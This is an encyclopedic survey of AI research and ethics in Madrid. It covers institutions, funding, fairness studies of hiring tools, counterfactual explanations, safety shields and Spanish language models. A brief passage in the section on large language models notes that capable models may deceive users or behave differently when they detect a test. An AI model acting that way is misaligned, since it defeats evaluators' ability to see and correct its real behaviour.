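# AI research and AI ethics at Madrid's universities and research institutes

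## The institutions, their AI groups and who pays for them

The Madrid region has six public universities: the Politécnica (UPM), the Autónoma (UAM), the Complutense (UCM), Carlos III (UC3M), Alcalá and Rey Juan Carlos. Researchers at all six work on artificial intelligence (AI), and some also work on AI ethics, the study of how people ought to build, use and limit AI systems. The region also has several private universities, including IE University. The regional government founded a network of seven research institutes called IMDEA, of which IMDEA Software and IMDEA Networks are the closest to AI.

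Most of the AI research is machine learning, in which an algorithm fits a rule to examples instead of a person writing the rule. For example, an algorithm can use ten thousand old loans, and whether each borrower repaid, to produce a rule that can be applied to new borrowers. Language models, which chatbots such as ChatGPT run on, learn from large amounts of text to predict and produce text. A learned rule can be accurate on average but unfair to some group, or too complex for anyone to explain why it led to a particular loan being refused. Much of the ethical work in Madrid starts from these two problems.

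The money comes from the region, the Spanish state, the European Union and companies, often in combination. General university funding is by far the largest part. In April 2026 the regional government said its agreement with the six rectors was worth 14.8 billion euros up to 2031 (Comunidad de Madrid, 2026). The state is adding 170 million euros over six years for more than a thousand new lecturers at the same universities, according to *Morant signs the agreement to create the National Centre for Neurotechnology* (2024), a release from La Moncloa, the prime minister's office. In an interview with Saura, *Contributing to the Future of AI and Data Science*, the Complutense computer scientist Carlos Gregorio Rodríguez complained of underfunding and of the regional government's "short-sightedness". Grants specifically for AI are far smaller than these sums, but they have more influence on which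 questions researchers take up.

### The groups and their subjects

Universities count generously when they describe their own strengths. The map of AI research that UC3M (2021) drew up for companies includes groups of labour lawyers and philosophers, as well as a plasma-thruster team whose entry names no AI technique. Fewer groups have AI, or something close to it, at the centre of their work.

| Institution | Main groups and what they study |
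|---|---|
| UPM (public) | Computational Intelligence Group (Pedro Larrañaga, Concha Bielza): Bayesian networks. Ontology Engineering Group: formal vocabularies for data. AIDA (David Camacho): machine learning, social networks, disinformation. NLP-DL (Alejandro Martín): language models and their weaknesses |
| UAM (public) | Biometrics group (Julián Fiérrez, Aythami Morales and others): recognising people by face and behaviour. Machine learning group (Alberto Suárez and others): statistical learning. Instituto de Ingeniería del Conocimiento (IIC), on the campus: applied AI, including language models |
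| UC3M (public) | Signal Processing and Learning (Antonio Artés): probabilistic learning, with medical uses. Machine Learning for Data Science (Jerónimo Arenas). Robotics Lab (Carlos Balaguer and others). Big data institute with Banco Santander (Rosa Lillo) |
| UCM (public) | GAIA: reasoning from past cases. NIL: generating text and stories |
| IE University (private) | Law, governance and business uses of AI |
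| IMDEA Software (regional) | Methods for proving that programs are correct and secure |
| IMDEA Networks (regional) | Data networks, and what apps and websites do with personal data |

The Politécnica's work on Bayesian networks and ontologies began before the current boom in language models. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows join variables (smoking, lung disease, a cough) and each variable has a table of probabilities that depend on the variables pointing to it. A doctor who observes a cough can use the network to calculate how likely lung disease is and see which links the calculation used. In computing, an ontology is a formal list of the concepts in a field and the relations between them, which lets software match "physician" in one database with "doctor" in another.

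Two groups at Universidad Politécnica de Madrid work on disinformation. Camacho's AIDA has more than 400 publications and 50 competitive research and industrial projects, according to the university's *Research groups*. Martín's NLP-DL, which appears to be newer, has a narrower focus. It studies how robust language models are and where they fail, and builds tools that look for coordinated campaigns on social networks. Its listed research lines also include explainable AI and the responsible use of AI.

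Researchers at the Complutense work on case-based reasoning, in which a program stores solved problems, retrieves those most like a new one and adapts their solutions. This makes its answers easier to explain, because the program can show the user the precedent it relied on. Juan Antonio Recio García, a professor in the department of software engineering and AI, heads an AI chair sponsored by the German engineering company Bosch. Recio García told Saura that Bosch and the chair pay for board and lodging for selected students on a summer course, where each student develops an AI application with ethical implications. The mentors come from ALFIE, a European project that aims to build AI tools free of bias. From the academic year 2027–28, the Complutense and the University of Bologna will lead a joint master's degree in applied data science, with one of its four specialisations for the legal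 professions.

### ELLIS Unit Madrid

Madrid's six public universities all take part in ELLIS Unit Madrid. ELLIS, the European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems, is a network founded in 2018 that aims to make the best machine-learning research possible in Europe. It admits local groups that meet its criteria as "units". Madrid's unit started on 1 June 2022, the 35th in the network and the second in Spain. ELLIS's founding announcement named Larrañaga as director and Bielza as co-director, both from the Politécnica; by May 2026 Artés of UC3M and Antonio G. Marqués of Rey Juan Carlos had replaced them. ELLIS's *Unit Madrid* lists no participating institutions besides the six universities, so IE University and the IMDEA institutes are not included.

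The unit's stated focus is "interpretable probability-based causal machine learning methods for dynamic scenarios". A person can follow how an interpretable model gets from data to an answer. A probability-based model also gives a measure of how uncertain its answer is. Causal methods try to predict what would happen if somebody intervened, for instance by changing a patient's dose, whereas ordinary machine learning finds only which things tend to occur together. In dynamic scenarios, data keep arriving, as they do from a heart monitor. The unit's agenda also includes quantum technologies.

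The projects that ELLIS (2026) lists range more widely, and almost every one has a different funder. The unit mainly brings together work that its members finance from other sources. The regional government funds CARE-CM, in which Artés's group at UC3M is building a model to assess suicide risk from health records and data from patients' digital devices. Spain's State Research Agency funds two projects on Parkinson's disease at the Politécnica, with the Gregorio Marañón hospital in Madrid. A seed fund at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology supports related work at the Politécnica on speech as an early sign of neurodegenerative disease. The European Union funds MLCARE, a doctoral network in personalised medicine that Pablo M. Olmos coordinates from UC3M.

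The ELLIS unit does have some money of its own. UC3M's project record *Apoyo al desarrollo del nodo ELLIS de la Comunidad de Madrid* describes a contract from the regional education ministry to support the unit from 1 January 2025 to 31 December 2027, with Artés as principal researcher. The contract started two and a half years after the unit did, and the record doesn't give its amount.

The unit had only two ELLIS PhD students in May 2026. The MLCARE network alone had 14 doctoral candidates, though they are spread across Europe. More than 70 researchers and students from the public universities attended the unit's workshop in December 2025. Most doctoral students in Madrid are not in the ELLIS programme, so the number of ELLIS students shows the programme's reach there but is a poor measure of how many researchers the region trains.

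### The ENIA chairs

Another source of money is ENIA, the national AI strategy that the Spanish government first published in 2020. An ENIA chair is a research and training programme that a university runs with a company, not a professorship. Its public money comes from the European Union's pandemic recovery fund. The government opened the competition in November 2022, and in January 2024 the Ministry for Digital Transformation (2024) announced 15 national and 7 international chairs in about ten fields, including health, music and responsible AI. Ministerio para la Transformación Digital's *Propuesta provisional de resolución de concesión de la convocatoria Cátedras ENIA 2022* (2024) sets the total at just under 16 million euros, or about 727,000 euros a chair.

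Public funding for the chairs ended on 31 December 2025, but the terms require every chair to keep going until at least 31 December 2026 and to pay for that last year entirely out of its own funds. The ministry had stressed that the chairs should be sustainable, and a year without subsidy is a reasonable test of whether a university and its partner want the programme enough to pay for it. The test is short, however, and was nearly over by early December 2026. From January 2027, these rules do not require any chair to continue.

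Five universities in the Madrid region applied for chairs. Ministerio de Transformación Digital's *Resolución de la Secretaría de Estado de Digitalización e Inteligencia Artificial* (2023) lists the admitted applications: UAM on responsible AI, UC3M on the data economy, Alcalá on aeronautics and aerospace, Rey Juan Carlos on "data driven solutions" and the private university CEU San Pablo on the risks of generative AI. The Politécnica and the Complutense do not appear. Admission meant only that an application could go forward. UAM and UC3M got their chairs. Alcalá very probably did too, because aeronautics is among the fields of the winning chairs and nobody else had applied in it. The list shows only that Rey Juan Carlos and CEU San Pablo applied.

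UAM's partner is Veridas, a Spanish company that sells face and voice identity checks. The university's biometrics researchers make up the chair, the Cátedra ENIA UAM-VERIDAS. According to its website, the chair advertised two postdoctoral and five doctoral posts in March 2024. Its members have helped run a workshop on responsible processing of face images and two rounds of a face-recognition competition that uses synthetic data (artificial faces instead of photographs of real people). They have also worked on tests to determine whether a given picture was in a model's training data.

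A university can learn a good deal from a company that runs face recognition on real customers. But Veridas has a commercial interest in the conclusion that face recognition becomes acceptable once engineers have made it accurate and fair, rather than the conclusion that some uses should not exist. The chair's website states no safeguards and does not say who chooses the research questions, whether the company may see or delay results before publication, or how members declare an interest. This is not evidence of interference, and the researchers present much of their work at open scientific conferences, where competitors can criticise it in detail. Still, outsiders have to take the chair's independence on trust, even though its research is closely related to the company's products.

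UC3M's chair, AImpulsa, works with Universia through Santander Universities, part of the Santander banking group. Rosa Elvira Lillo heads both the chair and the university's big data institute, which already carries the bank's name. The university chose its partner through a formal selection procedure, which UC3M's *Resolución del Vicerrector de Política Científica* (2023) concluded in February of that year. A procedure for selecting partners does not protect researchers who later reach an unwelcome result.

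The chair's plan (UC3M, 2024) has technical and economic goals. The researchers want fair algorithms whose workings people can interpret, and a "personal data economy" that is better for people than the present one, in which large technology companies collect the data and take the profit. They prefer incentives to strict regulation and sanctions, which they argue may achieve little, or even backfire, in some complex situations. They propose to use game theory and mechanism design, the branch of economics concerned with finding rules under which self-interested parties produce a desired result. This approach would suit a large bank, but the argument may still be sound, and the plan does include penalties for the use of harmful algorithms.

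Little is on record about the future of either chair. The newest item on the UAM chair's website dates from May 2025, seven months before the subsidy ended, and UC3M's announcement includes no plan for after the subsidy.

### What the regional government has promised and what is running

The Comunidad de Madrid has announced more AI projects than it has opened. On 18 May 2026 its minister for digital affairs, Miguel López-Valverde, promised an AI "centre of excellence". According to the press release from the Comunidad de Madrid (2026), the centre would mainly serve the government's own offices, although its name suggests a research institute. It would provide assistants that manage e-mail, draft documents and prepare presentations, and a "sovereign" cloud on which the administration would store its data and run its models. It would also help universities. Ten days later the Comunidad de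 Madrid (2026) added that the French AI company Mistral was collaborating on a planning tool as part of the centre.

La Crónica del Henares' *Madrid y Plug and Play* (2026) reported that the centre still had no opening date or public budget by 25 September. Engineers had begun installing the cloud in Alcalá de Henares in August. The region had also signed a letter of intent with Plug and Play, a Californian company that connects start-ups with large firms and governments, but had not named a sum or a deadline. The regional administration does run 102 AI applications, 76 of them in the health service, but it had these before the region announced the centre.

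The region has also promised to buy the quantum computer for the Politécnica. Such a machine calculates with quantum states instead of ordinary bits and could be much faster for certain problems. The Comunidad de Madrid (2026) said in a release of 5 May that the IMDEA institutes, hospitals and small companies would be able to use it, and that it would be the first in Spain to operate from a public university. How much it would help AI is an open research question. At the Complutense, Miguel Ángel Martín-Delgado leads a national project on quantum algorithms for AI and AI methods for correcting errors in quantum machines.

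Work on quantum communication is further along. IMDEA Software's *The MADQuantum-CM project places Madrid at the forefront of the quantum internet* (2026) marked the end of a regional project that the Politécnica coordinated. The partners included UAM, the Complutense and the two IMDEA institutes closest to AI. In November the regional government was preparing a law to replace its 1998 science law, with a committee to monitor international research projects, according to López Quiroga's *Ley de Ciencia de Madrid con un comité de seguridad pionero* (2026).

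The region's biggest commitment in this area is to the National Neurotechnology Centre, or Spain Neurotech, on the UAM campus. The centre is meant to combine neuroscience, AI and ethics, and its aims include treatments for conditions such as Alzheimer's, Parkinson's and depression. A department for ethical and legal questions features prominently in the plan. In December 2024 the Comunidad de Madrid (2024) approved 78 million euros for the centre until 2037. The state is contributing 120 million, with 40 million in recovery money at the outset and 80 million between 2026 and 2037, and UAM is contributing 2 million. The regional share averages 6 million euros a year over the 13 years from 2025, and it has to cover more than AI.

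The centre is also well behind its first timetable. La Moncloa's *Signing of the protocol with the Community of Madrid* (2022) set out plans for a start in 2023 and, eventually, about 200 researchers and other staff in 4,500 square metres of an existing building. The three partners signed the founding agreement only in December 2024. The consortium exists as a legal body and signed an agreement with the state's lawyers for legal assistance in September 2025, published in the official gazette as BOE's *Resolución de 23 de septiembre de 2025, de la Subsecretaría* (2025). This does not show that the centre has a working laboratory, and in an undated planning document for another of its projects, UAM still expected to host the centre "soon".

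## What "trustworthy AI" means in the laboratories: fairness, explanation and guarantees

"Trustworthy AI" is a term from European policy. In 2019 an expert group appointed by the European Commission defined it as AI that is lawful, ethical and robust. The group listed seven requirements: human oversight, technical robustness and safety, privacy, transparency, fairness, social and environmental well-being, and accountability. Researchers can't measure most of these directly, so a laboratory has to pick one, such as fairness, and replace it with something it can calculate. Much of the debate is about whether that measure is a good substitute.

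Many researchers use "AI safety" in a narrower sense, to mean making very capable models do what their makers intend. Research on trustworthy AI typically deals with ordinary systems that work badly for some people, such as a credit model that rejects too many applicants from one neighbourhood. In AI safety, the concern is typically a system that can plan and act by itself and pursues something its makers did not want. Work on robustness belongs to both fields. But a model that passes every fairness test could still deceive its users, and one that does exactly what its makers intend will discriminate if they want it to.

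UAM's research on fairness and the Politécnica's on explanation belong to trustworthy AI. IMDEA Software's work on guarantees is closer to AI safety, because it assumes that a learned controller may do something nobody wanted.

### Fairness: who gets on the shortlist

Demographic parity requires equal rates of favourable decisions across groups. Suppose an employer is drawing up a shortlist. Write ŷ = 1 for a candidate who gets on it, and z for gender (0 for men, 1 for women). The condition is then:

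P(ŷ = 1 | z = 0) = P(ŷ = 1 | z = 1)

In words, a man and a woman picked at random from the applicants have the same probability of making the shortlist. US employment law has a rough version of this, the four-fifths rule, under which a group's selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate is a first sign of discrimination, though not proof.

Real hiring tools and their data are usually private, so Peña, Serna and colleagues (2020), in *Bias in Multimodal AI*, built an artificial test at UAM. They generated 24,000 synthetic CVs, each with a gender, an ethnic group, a face photograph and 12 measures of merit such as education, experience and languages. They calculated a fair score for each CV from the merits alone, using weights set after consulting a recruitment expert. Then they created biased scores by taking points off candidates from particular groups, as a prejudiced recruiter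 might. They trained neural networks on 19,200 of the CVs and used the networks to rank the other 4,800.

When the model was trained on the fair scores, its top 100 candidates were 51% men and 49% women. When it was trained on the gender-biased scores and the CVs included a gender field, 87% were men. Deleting the gender field brought the split back to 50–50, but only because the researchers had generated the merits without regard to gender, so the remaining data held no information about it. When they added information from the photographs, still without the gender field, 77% were men, even though the network that processed the photographs had been trained to recognise individual faces, not gender.

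Real CVs are full of such traces, which researchers call proxies. A network learns to use whatever inputs best predict the scores in its training data, and if those scores are biased, anything that correlates with gender will help. To counter this, Peña and colleagues added a penalty during training for any gender or ethnic information that a detector could still find in the numerical description of the face. This brought the gender split back to 50–50 and cut the largest gap between ethnic groups from 37 percentage points to 5. *Exploring Fusion Techniques in Multimodal AI-Based Recruitment* (2024) used the same dataset to extend the test, comparing ways of combining text, images and tables.

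In *Addressing Bias in LLMs* (2025), partly funded by the UAM-Veridas chair, Peña, Fierrez and colleagues moved from photographs to text. Each CV now included a short biography, which either BERT or RoBERTa converted into numbers. Both are early language models that are small by today's standards and can't hold a conversation. A second network, which had no gender field among its inputs, combined these numbers with the candidate's merits to predict a score.

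The researchers also checked a second measure, equality of opportunity. It looks only at candidates who deserve a place (y = 1) and requires that men and women among them have the same probability of getting one:

P(ŷ = 1 | z = 0, y = 1) = P(ŷ = 1 | z = 1, y = 1)

These are the results for BERT with a shortlist of 500. The ratio is the smaller group's share of the list divided by the larger group's.

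| Training | Men / women on the list | Ratio | Deserving men found | Deserving women found | All deserving candidates found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair scores | 48.6% / 51.4% | 0.946 | 76.8% | 79.6% | 78.2% |
| Biased scores | 69.4% / 30.6% | 0.441 | 87.6% | 54.8% | 71.2% |
| Biased scores, gendered words masked | 50.8% / 49.2% | 0.969 | 74.4% | 76.4% | 75.4% |
| Biased scores, gender removed inside the network | 54.2% / 45.8% | 0.845 | 86.4% | 79.6% | 83.0% |

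Training on biased scores hurt the employer as well as the women, since the tool found fewer of the deserving candidates overall.

The first remedy in the table changes the text used to train the tool. The researchers calculated how much each word contributed to each of the biased tool's predictions. For each gender in each labour sector, they collected the words that mattered most often and looked for ones related more to gender than to the job. These included "husband" and "children" for women in education, and "engineering" and "economics" for men in the same sector. They then masked the gendered words and trained the tool again. However, masking a word like "engineering" may also remove real information about a candidate.

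The second remedy changes the training and leaves the text as it is. The researchers attached a small extra network that tries to guess gender from the main network's intermediate numbers, and trained the main network to predict the scores while making the guesser fail. This tool found more of the deserving candidates than any other tool, even the one trained on fair scores, which is surprising. But it found men at a rate almost seven points higher than women. The tables give single figures, with no spread over repeated training runs, so it is hard to know whether its advantage over the tool trained on fair scores would appear again.

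The fairer remedy depends on the measure used, and the measures can conflict more sharply than they do here. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for 120 places, and 80 of the men but only 40 of the women are qualified. A perfect selector picks those 120 people. Equality of opportunity holds because every qualified person gets a place, but demographic parity fails because 80% of the men are selected and only 40% of the women. Selecting 60 of each restores parity, but 20 qualified men then miss out while every qualified woman gets a place. To satisfy both measures and fill all 120 places, the employer would also have to replace ten of the qualified women with unqualified women.

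The UAM data can't show this conflict, because the researchers designed the data so that men and women had equal merits. They also knew the fair scores, because they had calculated them. An employer usually has only the record of past decisions, and if those decisions were prejudiced, the record of who "deserved" a place is prejudiced too. Measuring equality of opportunity against that record would then count the old prejudice as fair.

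Employers can now use much larger models that follow written instructions, and the simplest remedy for gender bias is to tell the model to ignore gender. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) found that such instructions can work in controlled tests but often fail when the input includes realistic detail. That is a reason to prefer UAM's approach of removing the gender information altogether, although Peña and colleagues have demonstrated it only on small models and against a bias they introduced themselves.

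### Explanation: what would have changed the decision

A counterfactual explanation is the smallest change to a case that would have changed the system's decision. For example, a bank might score applicants by subtracting twice their debt from their yearly income, both in thousands of euros, and lend to anyone who scores at least 20. Ana earns 30,000 euros and owes 8,000, so her score is 30 − 16 = 14 and the bank refuses. She would have got the loan if she had owed 5,000 or earned 36,000. If "smallest" means the shortest straight line from Ana's figures to acceptable ones, the counterfactual combines 1,200 euros more income with 2,400 less debt, which gives 31.2 − 11.2 = 20.

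A bank could repeat this calculation for each applicant, but *Optimal transport group counterfactual explanations* (Valero-Leal, Bischl and colleagues, 2026) identifies several drawbacks. Similar people can get different advice. Many people can also get the same advice when they can't all follow it. In a housing market, for example, the calculation may direct every buyer to the one nearest affordable house. The bank also has to start again whenever somebody joins the group.

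Three of the five authors work at the Politécnica, including Larrañaga and Bielza, and the other two in Munich. Their paper, which the International Conference on Machine Learning accepted for its July 2026 meeting in Seoul, proposes learning one rule for the whole group. In its basic form the rule is g(x) = Ax + b. Here x is the list of a person's figures, b is a shift that is the same for everyone, and A is a table of numbers that can stretch the figures or mix them. An optimisation program then looks for the A and b that move the group as little as possible, by minimising the average squared distance between each person's old and new position:

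(1/n) Σ ‖xᵢ − g(xᵢ)‖²

The solution has to meet two conditions. First, the classifier must give every member, once moved, a high enough score for the desired decision. Second, the rule must not distort the group too much, so the distance between any two members may grow to at most K times its original value and shrink to no less than 1/k of it. The limit on shrinking stops everyone from landing on the same house. Such problems belong to optimal transport, the mathematics of moving a whole distribution from one place to another at the lowest total cost.

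In the loan example, Luis earns 40,000 euros and owes 12,000, a score of 16. On his own, he would need 800 euros more income and 1,600 less debt. If K and k are both 1, the main versions of the rule give everybody the same shift. That shift has to be large enough for Ana, so Luis gets her advice and has to make changes 50% larger than he needs. Higher values of K and k allow more individual advice that requires smaller changes.

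Valero-Leal and colleagues tested the method on 300 groups from 15 datasets, using logistic regression, a simple classifier with a flat boundary between yes and no. For 90% of the problems, the more flexible versions of the rule had less than 1.7 times the cost of the lowest-cost method. The researchers call the extra cost "negligible" in the abstract, but in the discussion they put it at 30% above separate explanations for each person, which is a meaningful difference for somebody who has to pay off the debt.

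The researchers also compared the rule with a method that moves each member separately under the same limits on distortion. With the strictest limits, that method found no solution in about 35% of cases. When it did find one, it did better than the new rule but took about 1,000 times as long. The new rule also did not always move every member across the boundary, so an applicant could follow its advice and be refused again. This happened more often when the researchers allowed more distortion.

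Such an explanation can be exactly right about the classifier without showing what really drives the outcome. Ana's explanation is true of the bank's formula because it follows from it, but it doesn't show whether the formula is a good guide to who repays. Valero-Leal and colleagues' example, from Californian housing data, shows the difference. They took a group of homes that a classifier had labelled cheap and calculated how to turn them into expensive ones. Part of the answer was to move them south. No owner can do that, but an auditor learns from it that the classifier relies heavily on location. To make the rule easier to read, the researchers drew it as a Bayesian network, the kind of diagram that Larrañaga and Bielza's group specialises in.

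Advice that people can follow may also go wrong, because their figures depend on one another. Ana could sell her car to pay off her debt and then lose the job she drives to. *A Consistent Extension of Discrete Optimal Transport Maps for Machine Learning Applications* (2021) points out that nearest-change explanations treat the inputs as independent. The alternative, causal reasoning, requires a full model of what causes what, which people rarely have. Valero-Leal and colleagues leave for future work the question of which changes people can make. Their experiments measure cost, distortion and validity, but don't test whether people understand the explanations.

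### Guarantees: shields at IMDEA Software

Fairness and explanation are matters of degree, but César Sánchez and co-authors at IMDEA Software want a proof that a system will never break a given rule. They work with controllers, for robots and other systems, that learn by trying actions and receiving numerical rewards. A controller can learn that collisions reduce its reward, but training doesn't rule them out. The researchers therefore add a shield, a separate program that checks the controller's proposed actions and replaces any that would break the rule.

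Most earlier shields could handle only statements that are true or false, such as "the robot turned left". Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories*, extended them to rules about numbers. In their small example, a system receives a whole number x at each step and has to answer with a whole number y. The rule has two parts:

- If x is below 10, the next y must be above 9.
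- If x is 10 or more, the present y must be at most x.

To compute the shield, a program first replaces each comparison (x < 10, y > 9, y ≤ x) with a true-or-false variable and adds a formula that records which combinations are possible. If x is 5, y can't be both above 9 and at most 5. This reduces infinitely many numbers to a handful of cases. The program then treats the rule as a game against an opponent who picks every x, and works out which answers let the system keep complying forever. When the system is running, the shield lets those answers through. If the controller proposes any other answer, a solver finds a permitted number, and engineers can ask for the one closest to the proposal.

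Suppose x takes the values 15, 15, 7, 5 and 10, and the controller outputs 6, 5, 13, 16 and 11 for y. The first four outputs are acceptable. At the fifth step, y must be above 9 because the previous x was below 10, and at most 10 because the current x is 10. The shield therefore changes 11 to 10, the only value that meets both conditions, and leaves the other outputs unchanged. Because the shield needs only the controller's outputs, the proof holds even for a neural network that nobody understands.

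Rodríguez and colleagues compared their shields with an earlier method on 13 rules. Their shields took an average of 0.157 milliseconds to produce a final output, compared with 0.557 for the earlier method, and took less than half as long on the true-or-false part of the work. These timings show that a shield can keep up with a fast controller, but they don't measure how much safer a robot would be. Spanish and European public money paid for part of the research, along with a grant to Rodríguez and Sánchez from the blockchain organisations Nomadic Labs and the Tezos Foundation.

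*Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Corsi et al., 2025), which Rodríguez and Sánchez co-wrote with researchers in California, came closer to practical use. The team applied shields to robot navigation and to a test environment with several moving particles. Before using a shield, they checked that it would always have a safe action available, even under rules that depend on the past, such as a ban on going round in loops. The shields did not lower the controllers' success rate, but some collisions still occurred, which the team attributed to the robot's limited sensing. The method also needs a known model of how the robot moves.

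Those collisions don't contradict the proof, because a proof about a shield covers only the written rule and the model of the world it starts from. If the rule is to keep away from whatever the laser detects, a robot can obey it perfectly and still drive into a glass door, because the laser may not detect the glass.

A rule can also be impossible to satisfy. If "at most x" in the example became "less than x", an x of 9 followed by an x of 10 would require a whole number above 9 and below 10, so no shield could exist for that rule. *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields* (Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that helps engineers find such mistakes. It writes the rule out for one step, then for two, and so on, and each time uses a solver to look for a sequence of inputs for which no possible answers satisfy the rule. On a version of this rule with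 smaller numbers, it finds nothing at one step, and at two steps it returns the inputs 1 and 2, from which an engineer can quickly work out what is wrong. If no fixed sequence is enough, the tool can look for inputs that depend on the system's earlier answers, though these explanations are harder to read. The tool can't detect that a consistent rule leaves something out, such as the glass door.

### Large language models and AI safety

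Shields can only partly constrain large language models. A shield could stop a model that operates software from deleting files outside a certain folder, because that rule is easy to write in logic. But nobody has a formula for "do not mislead the user". For aims like that, developers rely on alignment, which means training a model to behave as its makers intend, and on evaluations that test for harmful behaviour.

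Some work in Madrid borders on this. The NLP-DL group's research at the Politécnica is relevant to safety, whether a model fails because of an attacker or a flaw in training. UAM's recruitment study is also an evaluation of a kind. The researchers trained a tool on data with a bias they had chosen and measured whether it discriminated, so they knew where to look. People who evaluate the most capable models have to search for behaviour that nobody planned, in systems that may behave differently when they detect a test.

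## What counts as a Spanish language model

A "Spanish language model" can be a model trained from scratch on a lot of Spanish text, like ALIA, the Spanish government's family of public models. It can also be a foreign model adapted to Spanish, like RigoChat 2, which the IIC on the UAM campus made from a Chinese model. Many people, however, just want a model that does well on tasks in Spanish, wherever it comes from.

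These properties don't always go together. *ALIA and foundational models* (2025), an article on the government's open-data site, datos.gob.es, estimates that about 90% of the training text of today's large models is English. Even so, some of these models do better in Spanish than models with far more Spanish in their training. Training a model from scratch can occupy a supercomputer for months, while adapting an existing one can take a single processor less than a day.

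### Adapting a Chinese model: RigoChat 2

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in the first stage of training, when it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller dataset to change how it behaves. The Idanae chair at the Politécnica (2026) points out that few organisations have the energy and data for the first stage, so most start from somebody else's model.

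The IIC started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a publicly downloadable model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It has about seven billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Santamaría Gómez, García Subies and colleagues gathered 1.46 million samples from 18 sources and discarded most of them (*RigoChat 2*, 2025). Three computational linguists rated each source and rejected those with poor translations, too many anglicisms or content they couldn't check. One rejected source had a million samples. The final training set had 21,975 conversations, of which 16,870 came from OpenAssistant, a public collection with human ratings. The other 5,105 came from questions and answers that the institute's annotators had written about given texts.

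Each training example pairs a better answer with a worse one. For the institute's own questions, the researchers also collected answers from seven language models and assumed the human answer was always the best. One of the seven, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, scored the machine-written answers. The researchers paired the human answer with the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring machine answers, and also paired those two with each other.

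The training method, direct preference optimisation, makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one. Write π(y | x) for the probability that the model in training gives answer y to conversation x, and π₀(y | x) for the same probability in the original Qwen model. For a better answer b and a worse answer w, training minimises:

−log σ( β [ log (π(b | x) / π₀(b | x)) − log (π(w | x) / π₀(w | x)) ] )

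The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant that controls how close the model stays to the original. At the start the two models are identical, so the square bracket is 0 and the expression is log 2, or about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the better answer and halves that of the worse one, the bracket becomes log 4. With β at 0.1, a common choice, the expression then falls to 0.63. According to IIC's model card, the better answer had gained more than the worse one in 89% of pairs near the end of training.

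The researchers did not retrain all seven billion parameters. They used low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original model and learns small corrections to it. Most of a model's parameters are in large tables of numbers, or matrices. A matrix W with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns has 16 million entries. Instead of changing each entry, low-rank adaptation adds the product of two thin matrices:

W + BA

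If the rank is 8, B has 4,000 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 4,000 columns. Each has 32,000 entries, so training sets only 64,000 numbers, or 0.4% of 16 million. But the correction is less flexible, because A reduces the 4,000 input numbers to 8, and B computes its output from only those 8. The IIC used a rank of 64, which means 512,000 numbers, or 3.2%, for a matrix of this size.

This saves a lot of memory because the training program stores working figures only for the numbers it changes. Training took 8.5 hours on one Nvidia A100 AI processor.

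### What RigoChat's scores measure

Santamaría Gómez and colleagues compared 15 models in March 2025. In each task, the model had to answer a question using a text that contained the relevant information, as a customer-service assistant does when it searches a company's documents. Two of the test sets, AQuAS and RagQuAS, are public and cover many subjects. The private sets cover the policies of clothing shops and insurers, and consumer questions from the Madrid regional government's websites. The consumer questions also come in three distorted versions, with slang and spelling mistakes.

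| Model | Average of all eight scores | AQuAS | RagQuAS | Consumer questions | Consumer questions, most distorted | Shops | Insurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RigoChat 2 | 79.6 | 82.5 | 79.1 | 78.9 | 78.2 | 80.8 | 81.0 |
| GPT-4o | 78.3 | 85.2 | 77.9 | 78.0 | 77.1 | 78.6 | 80.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 77.2 | 80.9 | 77.4 | 77.8 | 72.9 | 78.1 | 79.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 76.6 | 81.9 | 80.5 | 72.9 | 71.6 | 77.7 | 78.9 |
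| Salamandra-7B-Instruct | 62.0 | 63.7 | 60.7 | 64.9 | 60.6 | 59.9 | 60.2 |

RigoChat 2 came first, 2.4 points above the Qwen model it started from and 1.3 above OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers estimated a margin of error of 0.5 points. However, four of the eight averaged scores come from the consumer questions. If each of the five test sets counts equally, the lead over Qwen is still 2.1 points, but the lead over GPT-4o shrinks to about 0.6. Salamandra, part of the ALIA family, came last of all 15. It is the only one of these five models that its developers trained from scratch with Spanish as a priority.

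The grader was Llama-3.1-8B, which compared each answer with a reference answer and scored it from 1 to 5. In a trial with 90 conversations, it gave the same score as human experts in only 43. The same model had ranked the machine-written answers used in training RigoChat 2, which gave RigoChat 2 an advantage over GPT-4o and the original Qwen.

The choice of grader can matter more than the differences in the table. Betancur's *Benchmarking LLMs on Custom Spanish Corpus*, another IIC comparison, measured how close each answer was in meaning to a reference answer. On shop questions, Stable LM 2 12B scored 0.86 and Llama 3 8B scored 0.73. In the RigoChat tests, with Llama 3.1 as the grader, Llama 3.1 itself scored slightly higher than Stable LM on shops. The Llama version had also changed, so the grader may not explain the whole reversal.

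On more general tests, adaptation had mixed effects. RigoChat 2 gained 2.5 points over Qwen on a Spanish version of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, but lost about four points each on an English reading test and a test of following precise instructions. Adaptation also lowered Qwen's average on the IIC's tests, from 77.2 to 70.4, when the researchers trained it to imitate good Spanish answers without comparing better and worse ones.

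These scores date from March 2025, and much stronger models have since replaced the ones in the table. The IIC's page for RigoChat 2 mentions no successor. Anyone can download the model for research, but the licence forbids commercial use, so a company that wants to use it commercially has to contact the institute or use a paid version through Amazon's cloud marketplace.

### Medical and legal text

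The IIC has also adapted models to specialised Spanish. RigoBERTa Clinical is an encoder, like the language models in UAM's recruitment study, and developers can use it to sort documents or mark every disease in a patient's record. García Subies, Barbero Jiménez and Martínez built it in a collaboration between the IIC and UC3M (*ClinText-SP and RigoBERTa Clinical*, 2025). They first assembled 26 million tokens of clinical Spanish, including case reports from medical journals, radiology reports, referrals from Chilean hospital waiting lists and texts from earlier research competitions. They then further trained RigoBERTa 2, the IIC's general encoder, by hiding words in these texts and making the model guess them.

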